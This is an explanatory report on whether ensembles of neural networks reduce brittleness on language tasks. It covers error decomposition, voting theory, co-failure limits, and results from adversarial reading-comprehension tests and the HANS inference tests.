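# Ensembles of neural networks and brittleness on language tasks

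## What are ensembles and brittleness?

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of trained models that process the same input separately. A rule then combines their outputs into one answer. The models in this report are neural networks that answer questions about a passage, judge whether one sentence follows from another, or write open-ended text. Such networks can be brittle, meaning they fail when a familiar input is changed in a way a competent reader would handle, such as a rewording, a typo or an irrelevant extra sentence. Because networks seldom make exactly the same mistakes, combining several might make a language system less brittle. Combining them often raises test scores, but higher scores don't necessarily mean the system is less brittle.

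The technique predates modern language models. Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, first tuned single networks by cross-validation (choosing settings by their results on held-out data), then showed that an ensemble of similar networks could reduce the remaining error. Dietterich (2000), in *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning*, explained that for this to work, the members must be accurate, meaning better than random guessing, and diverse, meaning that they make different errors on new data. He also gave three reasons to expect a gain. The statistical reason is that when data are scarce, many different models fit the training examples equally well, and averaging them lowers the risk of picking a bad one. The computational reason is that training is a local search that can get stuck, and combining searches from several starting points may come closer to the truth than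 any one of them. The representational reason is that a weighted combination can express patterns that no single member can.

The standard modern method comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell's *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). They trained several networks of the same design, five by default, on the same full dataset and averaged the predicted probabilities. Each network had its own random start and its own shuffling of the examples. An older method, bagging, trains each network on a random resample of the data, but a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and bagging made results worse in their experiments. Dietterich had reported a comparison on three small datasets in which bagging beat random starts, so bagging is not always worse. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues wanted better estimates of uncertainty.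 Their "deep ensemble" spreads its probabilities more widely on unfamiliar inputs, which is useful but doesn't guarantee that its answers are correct.

### Why two training runs differ

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights. The training program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. A number called the random seed determines the program's random choices, which in language-model training include the initial weights and the order of the data (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025, *PolyPythias*). Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, so runs that start from different weights tend to end with different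 ones.

How much networks differ from seed to seed depends on the task. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pre-trained language network, from five seeds. Fine-tuning continues a network's training on one specific task. Two runs gave the same answer to about 95% of the yes/no questions in a test called BoolQ. They agreed on only 72% of RTE, where the network judges whether one sentence implies another, and on 68% of COPA, a test of cause and effect. Accuracy on RTE and COPA also varied widely from seed to seed, so part of the disagreement probably reflects runs that trained badly.

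Training runs that start from scratch also diverge. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared small language models (up to 410 million weights) by the probabilities they gave to the next token, a word or piece of a word. Early in training, all the runs did little more than match word frequencies, and their predictions were similar. Once they began to use context, they diverged sharply, even though each was steadily improving. Later, the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest never did. By the end, predictions were most consistent across runs for frequent words and grammatical words such as "the", and least consistent for rare words, nouns and verbs.

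### What can be combined, and how

The deep ensemble is only one source of answers to combine. In rough order of how much the sources have in common, from least to most, researchers combine:

- language models from different developers, which differ in training data, size, design and vocabulary;
- networks of different designs with the same training data;
- several runs of one design from different random starts;
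- one model asked the same question in several wordings;
- repeated samples from one model given one prompt, since a language model usually picks its next token with some randomness.

Strictly speaking, the last two are not ensembles, because they use a single trained model. They can reduce the effects of chance variation in wording or sampling, but every answer still comes from the same weights.

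The simplest way to combine the members of an ensemble is to average their probabilities. With M members, the ensemble's probability for answer y to input x is p(y | x) = (1/M) Σ pₘ(y | x), and the system outputs the answer with the highest probability. A majority vote ignores the probabilities and counts each member's preferred answer. The two rules can disagree. If two members give "yes" a probability of 55% and a third gives it 10%, "yes" wins the vote two to one, but its average probability is 40%, so averaging returns "no".

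With large language models there are more options, and Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models*, sort them by when the combining happens. A router reads the question and picks one model before any of them answers. A cascade asks a cheap model first and passes the question to a stronger one if the cheap model's confidence is low. During writing, a system can average the members' probabilities token by token, though models from different developers split text into different tokens, so someone has to match up the vocabularies first. After the members have finished, a system can vote, select the best answer, or use fusion: a further model reads several of the answers and writes a new one. (Some researchers use "fusion" for merging the weights of several models into one. That yields a single model and no ensemble.)

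The rule for combining members' answers limits how much an ensemble can reduce brittleness. Voting and selection can only return an answer that some member gave, so they fail when every member is wrong. Fusion can in principle produce a correct answer that no member gave, but it can also make a correct answer wrong.

### Two ways to be brittle

Suppose a reading system has this passage: "The bakery on Mill Street opened in 1952 and moved to the harbour in 1987." Asked "When did the bakery move to the harbour?", it answers 1987, but asked "In what year did the bakery relocate to the waterfront?", it answers 1952. The system shows oversensitivity because it changes its answer when the question is reworded without any relevant change in meaning.

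If we keep the original question but add the sentence "The bookshop moved to the harbour in 1994" to the end of the passage, the system changes its answer to 1994. The new sentence shares most of its words with the question, but it is about a bookshop, and treating it as if it were about the bakery is an error called overstability. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, drew the distinction to separate reading systems from image classifiers, which were then notorious for changing their answer when someone added invisible noise to a picture.

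The two faults call for opposite corrections, since a system that ignored every small change would never be oversensitive but would be overstable. Still, a single cause can produce both. Suppose the system had learned to find the part of the passage that best matches the words of the question and return the nearest date. Rewording the question would weaken the match with the right clause, and the bookshop sentence would supply a competing match. A rule like this is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not the reason the answer is right.

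### Ordinary scores

Accuracy is the share of questions a system gets right. This works when the answer is a label such as "yes" or "no", but an answer in free wording can be partly right. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, each with an answer that is a stretch of text from the passage. A system might return "Danube delta" where the reference answer is "northern Danube delta". Exact match gives no credit for this. The F1 score gives partial credit by combining precision P, the share of the system's words that are in the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference's words that the system produced: F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Here P is 1 and R is 2/3, so F1 is 0.8. When a question has several acceptable answers, researchers score the system's answer against the best-matching one, as in *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM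 and Answer Pointer* (2016), and then average the scores over all questions. Jia and Liang call this average a reading system's accuracy.

By that measure, progress was quick. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the best F1 score on SQuAD rose from 67.75 in August 2016 to above the human level of 91.22 in September 2018. But SQuAD's test questions are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same source as its training questions, so a shortcut that works on the training data will usually work on them too.

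### Testing understanding by behaviour

Nobody can yet tell from a network's weights whether it understands a sentence, so researchers test how it behaves when a sentence's form doesn't reliably indicate its meaning. They have three main ways of creating such cases.

One way to test for brittleness is to edit the input in a known way and check whether the answer changes when, and only when, it should. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model paraphrase factual and mathematical questions. They discarded paraphrases that were too close to the original wording, and used two automatic checks to remove any whose meaning had changed. Human annotators agreed that 92 to 98% of a sample of pairs asked exactly the same thing. The researchers also switched off random sampling, so that any change in the answer came from the wording. Across 13 models,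 overall accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, but results on individual questions were much less stable. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wordings and 38.4% when each question took its most frequent grade across all wordings, yet those two grades differed for about 14% of the questions. This figure reached 23% for the least stable models, while GPT-4.1's was only 3% on school mathematics. Larger models and models that reasoned step by step were more stable.

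An out-of-distribution test uses data from a different source than the training data, often written so that a particular shortcut gives wrong answers. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language network BERT 100 times on one dataset for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples, both set by the random seed. All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test data. They were also tested on HANS, which includes sentence pairs with subject and object swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on the swapped pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, a difference that the ordinary scores did not predict.

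Adversarial tests go further than plain paraphrase tests, because the tester searches for inputs that make the system fail. The inputs must still be fair, meaning that a human reader would give the original answer. Jia and Liang added distracting sentences much like the one about the bookshop, and the average F1 of sixteen reading systems, several of them ensembles, fell from 75% to 36%. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which still describes current language models as brittle under paraphrase, points out that most paraphrase tests choose rewordings for faithfulness and variety without looking for the ones that cause failures. An average over ordinary rewordings can therefore make a system look sturdier than it would under a determined search.

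### Noise or shared habits

Each of these tests gives two scores, an ordinary one and one under the harder condition, and an ensemble can improve both without becoming any less brittle. Suppose a single network scores 80 on the ordinary test and 50 with distracting sentences, while an ensemble of five such networks scores 84 and 54. Both lose 30 points. If the ensemble had instead scored 84 and 65, it would have lost only 19 points, and combining the networks would have added some robustness. The question is whether combining networks reduces the loss or only raises the ordinary score.

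One simple expectation is that voting should cancel errors that are noise from a particular initialization or ordering of the training data. If three members are each wrong 20% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong only 10.4% of the time, and adding members would lower that further. The wide spread in HANS scores between seeds looks encouraging, because it means the scores are partly luck.

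If every run picks up the same errors from shared data or design, the members will be wrong together and voting won't correct them. McCoy and colleagues' runs fit this expectation too. All 100 runs got the same 526 of 9,815 ordinary test examples wrong, about a third of a typical run's errors, although some of those examples probably carry wrong labels. On the HANS examples built to defeat word-matching, which include the swaps, even the best run scored only 55%, where guessing gives 50%. Dietterich had already noted that voting makes the result worse when members err independently and are wrong more than half the time. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of human-like reasoning biases in language models, gives a milder example. The strength of each bias varied between models fine-tuned from three different seeds. Averaging over the seeds removed this variation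 and made the shared biases easier to see, and the averages correlated strongly with the biases of the original fine-tuned model.

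## Why does combining networks remove some errors and not others?

Simple mathematics shows how much combining networks can reduce chance errors and how it affects errors the networks share. The results differ between averaging numbers and counting votes, so a guarantee that holds for one can fail for the other.

### Disagreement and squared error

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, started from the observation that a million identical networks contain no more information than one. They made this exact for networks that output a number. Suppose the right value for some input is t, member m outputs vₘ, and the ensemble outputs the plain average v̄. Each member's error is the distance from its output to the average plus the distance from the average to the truth:

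vₘ − t = (vₘ − v̄) + (v̄ − t)

Now square both sides and average over the members. The cross term contains the average of (vₘ − v̄), which is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. That leaves

average of (vₘ − t)² = average of (vₘ − v̄)² + (v̄ − t)²

and therefore

squared error of the average = members' average squared error − members' spread around the average.

Krogh and Vedelsby called the spread "ambiguity". It is never negative, so the averaged prediction never does worse than the members do on average, and it does better whenever they disagree. The identity holds on every input, whatever the training method.

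It also works for classifiers that output probabilities. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) applies it to the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a perfect prediction (1 for the right answer, 0 for the rest). In the earlier example, three members gave "yes" probabilities of 55%, 55% and 10%, which average 40%. For simplicity, the calculation below counts only the error on "yes". If the right answer is "no", the members' average squared error is 0.205. Subtracting their spread, 0.045, gives 0.16, the squared error of the average. If the right answer is "yes", the same subtraction is 0.405 − 0.045 = 0.36. Averaging reduces the error by 0.045 either way, so the reduction can be calculated without knowing the right answer.

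Accuracy has no such guarantee. When the right answer is "yes", the ensemble's squared error is lower than its members' average, but the ensemble gets the question wrong even though two of its three members got it right. According to *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023), the error under right-or-wrong scoring has no additive split of this kind, and the effect of disagreement depends on the right answers.

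Wood and colleagues also argue against making members as diverse as possible, because diversity usually has a drawback. Krogh and Vedelsby, for example, trained five networks to fit a square wave from 200 examples, and held back a different set of examples from each network to make them disagree more. Holding back 40 examples per network gave about the same ensemble error as holding back none. Less training data tends to make each member worse, which can cancel the gain from disagreement.

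### The floor under an average

To see what happens as members are added, treat their errors as random quantities. Suppose each member's error averages zero and has variance s², and any two members' errors have correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the average of M errors is the sum of M variances of s² and M(M − 1) covariances of rs², all divided by M²:

[Ms² + M(M − 1)rs²] / M² = s²(r + (1 − r)/M)

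As M grows, the second term in the brackets approaches zero, but s²r stays the same. With r = 0.5, five members reduce the variance to 60% of a single network's, a hundred reduce it to 50.5%, and adding more can't reduce it below 50%.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this classical result by splitting each member's error into a part shared by all members, with variance s²r, and an individual part, with variance s²(1 − r). The individual parts tend to cancel when averaged, but the shared part is the same in every member, so averaging leaves it unchanged. Averaging also leaves a constant error unchanged, such as every network guessing 10% too high. A constant error has no variance, so it doesn't appear in the formula.

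Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, uses the formula to calculate an effective number of members, M/(1 + (M − 1)r), for M members with correlation r. This number never exceeds 1/r. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand members reduce random variation only about as well as ten independent ones. Correlations among good models can leave very little to gain from combining them. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of whether an answer is correct, and formed all ten possible three-judge juries from the best five. The juries' accuracy ranged from 88.82% to 89.61%, while the best judge alone scored 89.55%.

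### Voting, one question at a time

*Jury Theorems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a 1785 result by the French mathematician Condorcet about majority votes between two options. If each voter is right with the same probability p, above one half, and the voters err independently, then a larger group is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as it grows. Aksu shows that with n voters, the chance of a wrong majority is at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²). At p = 0.7, the majority among 101 voters is wrong less than once in 3,000 votes. If p is below one half, the same bound applies to the chance of a right majority, so adding voters makes the group more reliably wrong.

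Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) point out that real voters violate the independence premise, since the same evidence can mislead all of them. They instead assume that votes are independent given the voters' shared circumstances, and that voters are competent in more situations than not. Under these assumptions, larger groups still do better than small ones, but even a huge group can still be wrong.

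For neural networks, the shared circumstance that matters most is the question itself. Of all the networks that one training procedure could produce from different random starts, a fraction p would answer a given question correctly. The networks differ partly because training can pick up different useful features of the same data, an idea called multi-view learning. Training a new member draws another network from this pool, and for a fixed question the draws are independent. Condorcet's theorem therefore applies to each question separately, with that question's own p. As the ensemble grows, its majority vote converges on the right answer if more than half of the possible networks are right, and on the wrong one if fewer than half are.

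For each question, p is the probability that a network trained in a given way answers correctly. A single network's expected accuracy is the average of p over the questions. The accuracy of a majority vote among very many such networks is the share of questions where p is above one half, leaving aside exact ties. Two training procedures can therefore give the same expected accuracy for a single network but very different accuracies for a large vote.

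Suppose first that each network has a 70% chance of being right on every one of 100 two-choice questions. Five members then vote to 83.7%, and the limit is 100%. Now suppose instead that networks are right 90% of the time on 75 of the questions and only 10% of the time on the other 25. A single network still scores 70% on average, since 67.5 + 2.5 = 70, but a vote has much less to offer:

| Members voting | 70% chance on every question | 90% on 75 questions, 10% on 25 |
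|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 73.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 74.6% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 75.0% |
| No limit | 100% | 75% |

In the second case, using five members instead of one raises the expected number of correct answers on the easier questions from 67.5 to 74.4, but lowers it on the harder ones from 2.5 to 0.2, because a network that gets a harder question right is almost always outvoted. Across the whole test, any two members' errors have a correlation of about 0.57, even though their errors on each individual question are independent.

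Combining language models can't remove all their errors if the models tend to fail on the same questions. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) derives this limit from a statistical model of true-or-false questions. Each language model has a hidden score on each question, partly common to all the models and partly individual, and is wrong when its score falls below a threshold. If every model has error rate ε and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, no rule for combining the answers can have an error rate below Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are wrong 30% of the time, this minimum is about 5% at ρ = 0.1 and 23% at ρ = 0.5.

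When networks vote among more than two options, the right answer wins if it gets more votes than any other answer. 40% of the votes can be enough if the remaining votes are spread across many wrong answers, but not if they all go to the same one.

Voting can hide brittleness if the ensemble has enough members and most of them still answer correctly, but it makes brittleness worse if most of them answer wrongly. Suppose that adding a distracting sentence to a passage lowers the share of networks that answer a two-choice question correctly from 90% to 60%. A single network's chance of being right falls by 30 percentage points. A five-member vote's chance falls slightly more, from 99.1% to 68.3%, while a 101-member vote is still right about 98% of the time. If the distraction lowers the share to 40% instead, the 101-member vote goes from almost always right to almost always wrong.

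### What agreement and disagreement reveal

Users of several AI systems often see the individual answers as well as the majority, and may take a split as a sign of trouble. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often splits, defined as at least two votes on each side, appear even when Condorcet's premises hold. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet the panel splits in about 61% of votes. Splits are this common because 20 such advisers make two errors on average.

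As the panel grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become nearly certain. Sasahara and colleagues found that when each adviser is at least 80% accurate, a correct majority is more likely than a split at every panel size. Below 80%, splits eventually become more likely, starting at 14 advisers when each is 70% accurate and at 6 when each is 60% accurate. A narrow result still warrants some doubt. With 14 advisers at 70%, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6.

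Unanimity is harder to interpret, because networks can all agree on a wrong answer. In the table above, 1.4% of unanimous five-member votes are wrong in the first case, where errors are independent, compared with 25% in the second. The individual networks are equally accurate in both cases, so a user who knew only that accuracy couldn't tell how far to trust a unanimous vote.

The error identity implies that the members' average squared error can't be smaller than their spread. Strong disagreement therefore always means that some members are badly wrong, but members can also agree and be wrong. Disagreement can also be a poor way to find errors. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (Bernardino and Aparicio, 2026) compared two ways of choosing which of a classifier's decisions a human should review. When reviewers could check 10% of decisions, ranking them by disagreement among the members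 caught 13 to 65 percentage points fewer errors than ranking them by the uncertainty of the averaged prediction.

### The co-failure cap

Votes, routers and cascades all return an answer that some member gave, so they are wrong whenever every member is wrong. If β is the co-failure rate, the share of questions that every member gets wrong, their accuracy can't exceed 1 − β.

An oracle, a hypothetical selector that picks a correct member whenever there is one, reaches this cap exactly. Nobody can build one in general, because it would have to know which answers are right, but it is useful for comparison. Chen notes that a selection rule can improve on the best single member by at most that member's error rate minus β. The mistakes shared by all 100 of McCoy and colleagues' networks set the cap at 94.6% on ordinary test examples.

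A low co-failure rate leaves room for improvement, but a vote won't necessarily achieve it. In the case with 25 hard questions, five members have an expected co-failure rate of 14.8%, so an oracle would score 85.2%, while the vote scores 74.6%. With more members, the oracle approaches 100% because eventually some network gets each hard question right, but the vote never exceeds 75%.

Researchers often measure how similar two models' errors are and average this over all pairs. Chen proved that these pairwise correlations don't determine β once there are three or more members. His proof uses two sets of three members, which a test of four questions can represent:

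| Question | Set 1: members that are wrong | Set 2: members that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | C |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | A |

In both sets, each member gets two of the four questions wrong and each pair is wrong together on exactly one. Independent errors would give the same result, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet the co-failure rate is zero in set 1 and 25% in set 2. Set 2 still does better by majority vote, with three questions right to set 1's one. Pairwise correlations don't show how often all members fail together, so the co-failure rate has to be counted directly. Chen counted it for 67 language models on a mathematics test and found that all of them failed together more than twice as often as a standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted.

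Fusion can exceed the cap because the proof assumes that the output is one of the members' answers. Suppose the question is when and where the bakery in the earlier example moved. One member answers "1952, to the harbour" and another answers "1987, to Mill Street". Both are wrong, but a model that reads both answers alongside the passage could write the correct answer, "1987, to the harbour".

Averaging probabilities can also exceed the cap if there are at least three options. For example, if one member gives options A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and another gives them 10%, 40% and 50%, B has the highest average even though neither member ranks it first. This can't happen with two options, because if every member gives the wrong answer a probability above 50%, the average is also above 50%.

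### When a vote falls below its best member

The guarantee for averages compares the ensemble with the average performance of its members, but a user who could run the best member alone needs to compare the ensemble with that member. A vote beats its best member only if it changes more of that member's answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member even when the members' errors are independent, because every vote counts the same. Suppose three members with independent errors answer two-choice questions, and one is 90% accurate while the other two are 60% accurate. The weaker two correct the strong member when it is wrong and they are both right, which happens on 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6% of questions. They overrule it when it is right and they are both wrong, which happens on 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 14.4%. The vote is therefore 79.2%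 accurate, nearly 11 points below the best member. The weaker members would each have to be 75% accurate for the vote to match it. *Regret-weighted Bayes Fusion for Distributed Experimental Design* (2026) shows that a majority vote is the best rule when members are equally reliable and their errors are symmetric, but generally not otherwise. For weighted averages, Krogh and Vedelsby found that the best weight for a poor member, or for one too similar to the rest, can be zero.

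A majority vote among real language models can do worse than the best model in the group. Chen tested all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On average, the vote was 10 percentage points worse than the group's best member on a hard multiple-choice test and 2 points worse on a mix of easier tests.

Shared errors can make even a large group's vote less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and wrong votes do the most harm when they fall on the same option. The paper concludes that no way of combining the answers without labelled data can recover what the models collectively know. The vote's result alone doesn't establish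 this, because a rule that favoured the strongest model could have matched its 90.5%, although someone would first have to identify that model.

Individual accuracy isn't always enough to decide which models to combine. Turkmen and colleagues proved that if errors are independent and every model is better than chance, the best group of a given size consists of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, the most accurate models may not be the best group. In one of their examples, a group of mostly GPT models with an average accuracy of 81% got a medical question wrong because nearly all of them made the same mistake, while a more varied group averaging 72% got it right.

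## Did ensembles hold up on tests built to expose shallow reading?

Jia and Liang's 2017 test included both single and ensemble versions of five reading systems. All of these systems are now obsolete, but the two versions of each share a design, so comparing them shows directly whether combining networks reduces brittleness.

### Building a distracting sentence

Their main method, AddSent, generates distracting sentences like the earlier one about the bookshop. Take the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" A program first changes its meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones, so "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". The program then looks up a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park". About 50 handwritten rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into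 a statement, "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Finally, five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, and three others throw out any sentence that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer.

AddSent starts with up to five approved sentences per question. It tries each one at the end of the passage and keeps the one that gives the tested system its worst score. A milder version, AddOneSent, adds one of the approved sentences at random, without using the system's scores.

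Two other methods use strings of words that need not be grammatical. AddAny starts with ten random common words and repeatedly replaces them with other common words or words from the question to find a string that lowers the system's expected score. AddCommon runs the same search with common words only. Both searches run separately against each system, so a single network and an ensemble are tested on different strings.

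People coped well with the added sentences. In Jia and Liang's tests, the majority answer of three crowdworkers had an F1 score of 92.6 on the original passages, 89.2 under AddOneSent and 79.5 under AddSent. Much of the drop under AddSent comes from counting the worst of up to five attempts, which gives people more chances to make a mistake. When people answered incorrectly under AddSent, they took their answer from the added sentence 27% of the time, compared with 97% for the four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely.

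### Five ensembles against grammatical distractions

The table gives F1 scores on 1,000 SQuAD questions, with the single network first and the ensemble second.

| System | Original passages | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 75.5 → 80.0 | 34.3 → 34.2 | 45.7 → 46.9 |
| Match-LSTM | 71.4 → 75.4 | 27.3 → 29.4 | 39.0 → 41.8 |
| SEDT | 76.9 → 80.1 | 33.9 → 35.0 | 44.8 → 46.5 |
| ReasoNet | 78.2 → 81.1 | 39.4 → 39.4 | 50.3 → 49.8 |
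| Mnemonic Reader | 78.5 → 79.1 | 46.6 → 46.2 | 56.0 → 55.3 |

On the original passages, the ensembles scored an average of 3.0 points higher than the single networks. Their lead was only 0.5 points under AddSent and 0.9 under AddOneSent, and differences that small could be due to chance. In all five pairs, the ensemble lost more points than the single network under both methods. BiDAF's ensemble, for example, lost 45.8 points under AddSent, while the single network lost 41.2. AddSent picks its sentence to suit each system, which could have disadvantaged the ensembles, but AddOneSent doesn't, and its results were similar.

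In one of Jia and Liang's examples, a passage about quarterbacks states that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the question asks who was 38 in that game. BiDAF's ensemble answered correctly until "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" was added to the end of the passage, and then it answered "Jeff Dean". The ensemble tended to resist the distraction when the right sentence matched the question even better, which suggests that it relied on matching words even when it succeeded. Among the questions it still got right under AddSent, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it newly got wrong.

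Network design affected scores more than ensembling did. Mnemonic Reader scored about 6 points higher under AddSent than any other design, while no ensemble beat its own single version by more than 2.1. Jia and Liang suggest, but didn't test, that Mnemonic Reader did better because it has a layer that relates distant parts of the passage to each other, which may help it collect all the evidence for the right answer.

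A single BiDAF network trained from scratch on ordinary examples plus AddSent sentences that nobody had corrected scored 70.4 on AddSent, against 34.8 for a network trained only on ordinary examples. On a version of the test that put the distracting sentence at the start of the passage and used different fake answers, the scores were 39.2 and 34.3. The first network had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

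### Random words

Ensembles did much better than single networks against AddCommon, even though the search had adapted its words to the ensembles. BiDAF's score rose from 41.7 with one network to 52.6 with the ensemble, and Match-LSTM's rose from 38.9 to 51.0. These gains were far larger than the ensembles' gains on the original passages, so the ensembles were less brittle here, with the drop in score from the original passages shrinking from 33.8 to 27.4 points for BiDAF and from 32.5 to 24.4 for Match-LSTM.

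Under AddAny, which can also use words from the question, every system's score fell sharply. Match-LSTM scored 7.6 with one network and 11.7 with the ensemble, while BiDAF scored 4.8 with one network and did slightly worse with the ensemble, at 2.7. The search tailored a new string to each system, so these scores measure how well each system withstands an attacker who can query it many times, not how the systems compare on the same inputs.

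Jia and Liang compared the four systems on the same inputs by giving examples made for one system to the others. The BiDAF ensemble scored 46.4 on the strings that had cut the single BiDAF network's score to 4.8, so most of their effect depended on peculiarities of that one network. Strings made for the ensemble carried over better, and the single network scored 25.0 on them. AddSent examples carried over well between all four systems, and no system scored above 40.3 on examples made for another.

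A likely explanation is that the two kinds of distraction exploit different weaknesses. A string of common words has no connection to the question, so it works mainly by exploiting quirks in one network's weights, and members with different quirks can outweigh that network. A sentence that copies the question's wording exploits a habit that every member learned.

### A hundred runs of BERT

The 2017 systems had learned to read mostly from SQuAD itself. BERT, released in 2018, first learned from a large body of general text, so its runs might have had less need of shortcuts. HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), tests for three shortcuts in judging whether one sentence implies another:

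- Word overlap: a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. By this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: a sentence implies any unbroken stretch of itself. "The doctor near the actor danced" would then imply "The actor danced".
- Constituent: a sentence implies any complete grammatical unit inside it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would then imply "The artist slept".

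In half of the categories in HANS, the shortcut gives the right answer, and there the 100 BERT runs of McCoy and colleagues averaged 96 to 99%. The other categories contain pairs like those above, for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The runs' accuracy on these pairs was:

| Pairs on which the shortcut fails | Lowest run | Highest run | Average | Upper limit for a large vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
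| Word overlap, all kinds | 5% | 55% | 28% | 56% |
| Word overlap, subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 38% |
| Word overlap, passives | 0% | 4% | 1% | 2% |
| Subsequence | 1% | 14% | 5% | 10% |
| Constituent | 3% | 24% | 13% | 26% |

McCoy and colleagues didn't report a vote among the runs, so the last column is an inference from their averages. A vote gets a pair right only if at least half of the runs do. If a vote got a share q of the pairs right, the runs' average accuracy would therefore be at least q/2, even if every run failed on the other pairs. So q can be at most twice the average.

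The true figure is probably much lower than this limit. Pairs in the same category follow the same templates, so a run's chance of success is likely to be similar on all of them. If that chance were 19% for every swapped pair, a vote of five runs would be right about 5% of the time, and a vote of 100 almost never. On the pairs where the shortcut works, the same vote would almost always be right. Voting would therefore make the system follow the shortcut more consistently than a typical run.

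Averaging the runs' probabilities instead of counting votes could correct the answers on some of these pairs, but only if the wrong runs were far from certain. Even if 19% of the runs were right about a pair and completely certain, the other 81% would have to give the right answer a probability above 38%, on average, for it to win. The best single run would do better, but finding it takes labelled examples like those in HANS.

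A vote has less to correct on ordinary test examples, since any two runs agreed on 93.1% of them and all 100 runs got the same 66% right. Some of the 526 examples that every run got wrong require everyday knowledge, such as that someone who nods isn't shaking their head from side to side. Others pair sentences that share many words but differ in meaning, which McCoy and colleagues take as further evidence of the word-overlap shortcut.

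### Two groups of runs

The wide spread in HANS scores partly reflects two different strategies. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) mixed the weights of pairs of networks from the same 100 runs. A mixture of networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂ has weights αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, with α between 0 and 1. Some pairs could be mixed in any proportion without raising the error on ordinary test examples, but for others the error rose sharply partway between the two networks. Sorting the runs by how well they mixed produced two groups.

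The smaller group treated a sentence as an unordered collection of words, an approach that fails on swaps. The larger group was sensitive to sentence structure and did better on swaps, but it tended to use the constituent shortcut, which also depends on structure. Juneja and colleagues found a similar split among networks trained to recognise duplicate questions. There, networks near the boundary between the groups sometimes moved into the larger one later in training, while those at the centre of either group became more settled in it.

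A large vote would mostly side with the larger group, so it would be sensitive to structure, but that isn't enough for a good score. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) describe the better runs as only relatively successful, with accuracy of up to about 50% on the word-overlap pairs. They also located the difference between the groups by joining the early layers of one network to the late layers of another. When the join came early, the combined network worked almost as well as the originals, even if they came from different groups. When the join came in roughly the last quarter of the layers, accuracy clearly fell if the two networks came from different groups, but barely changed if they came from the same one. The runs seem to build similar representations of a sentence at first and differ mainly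 in how they use them.

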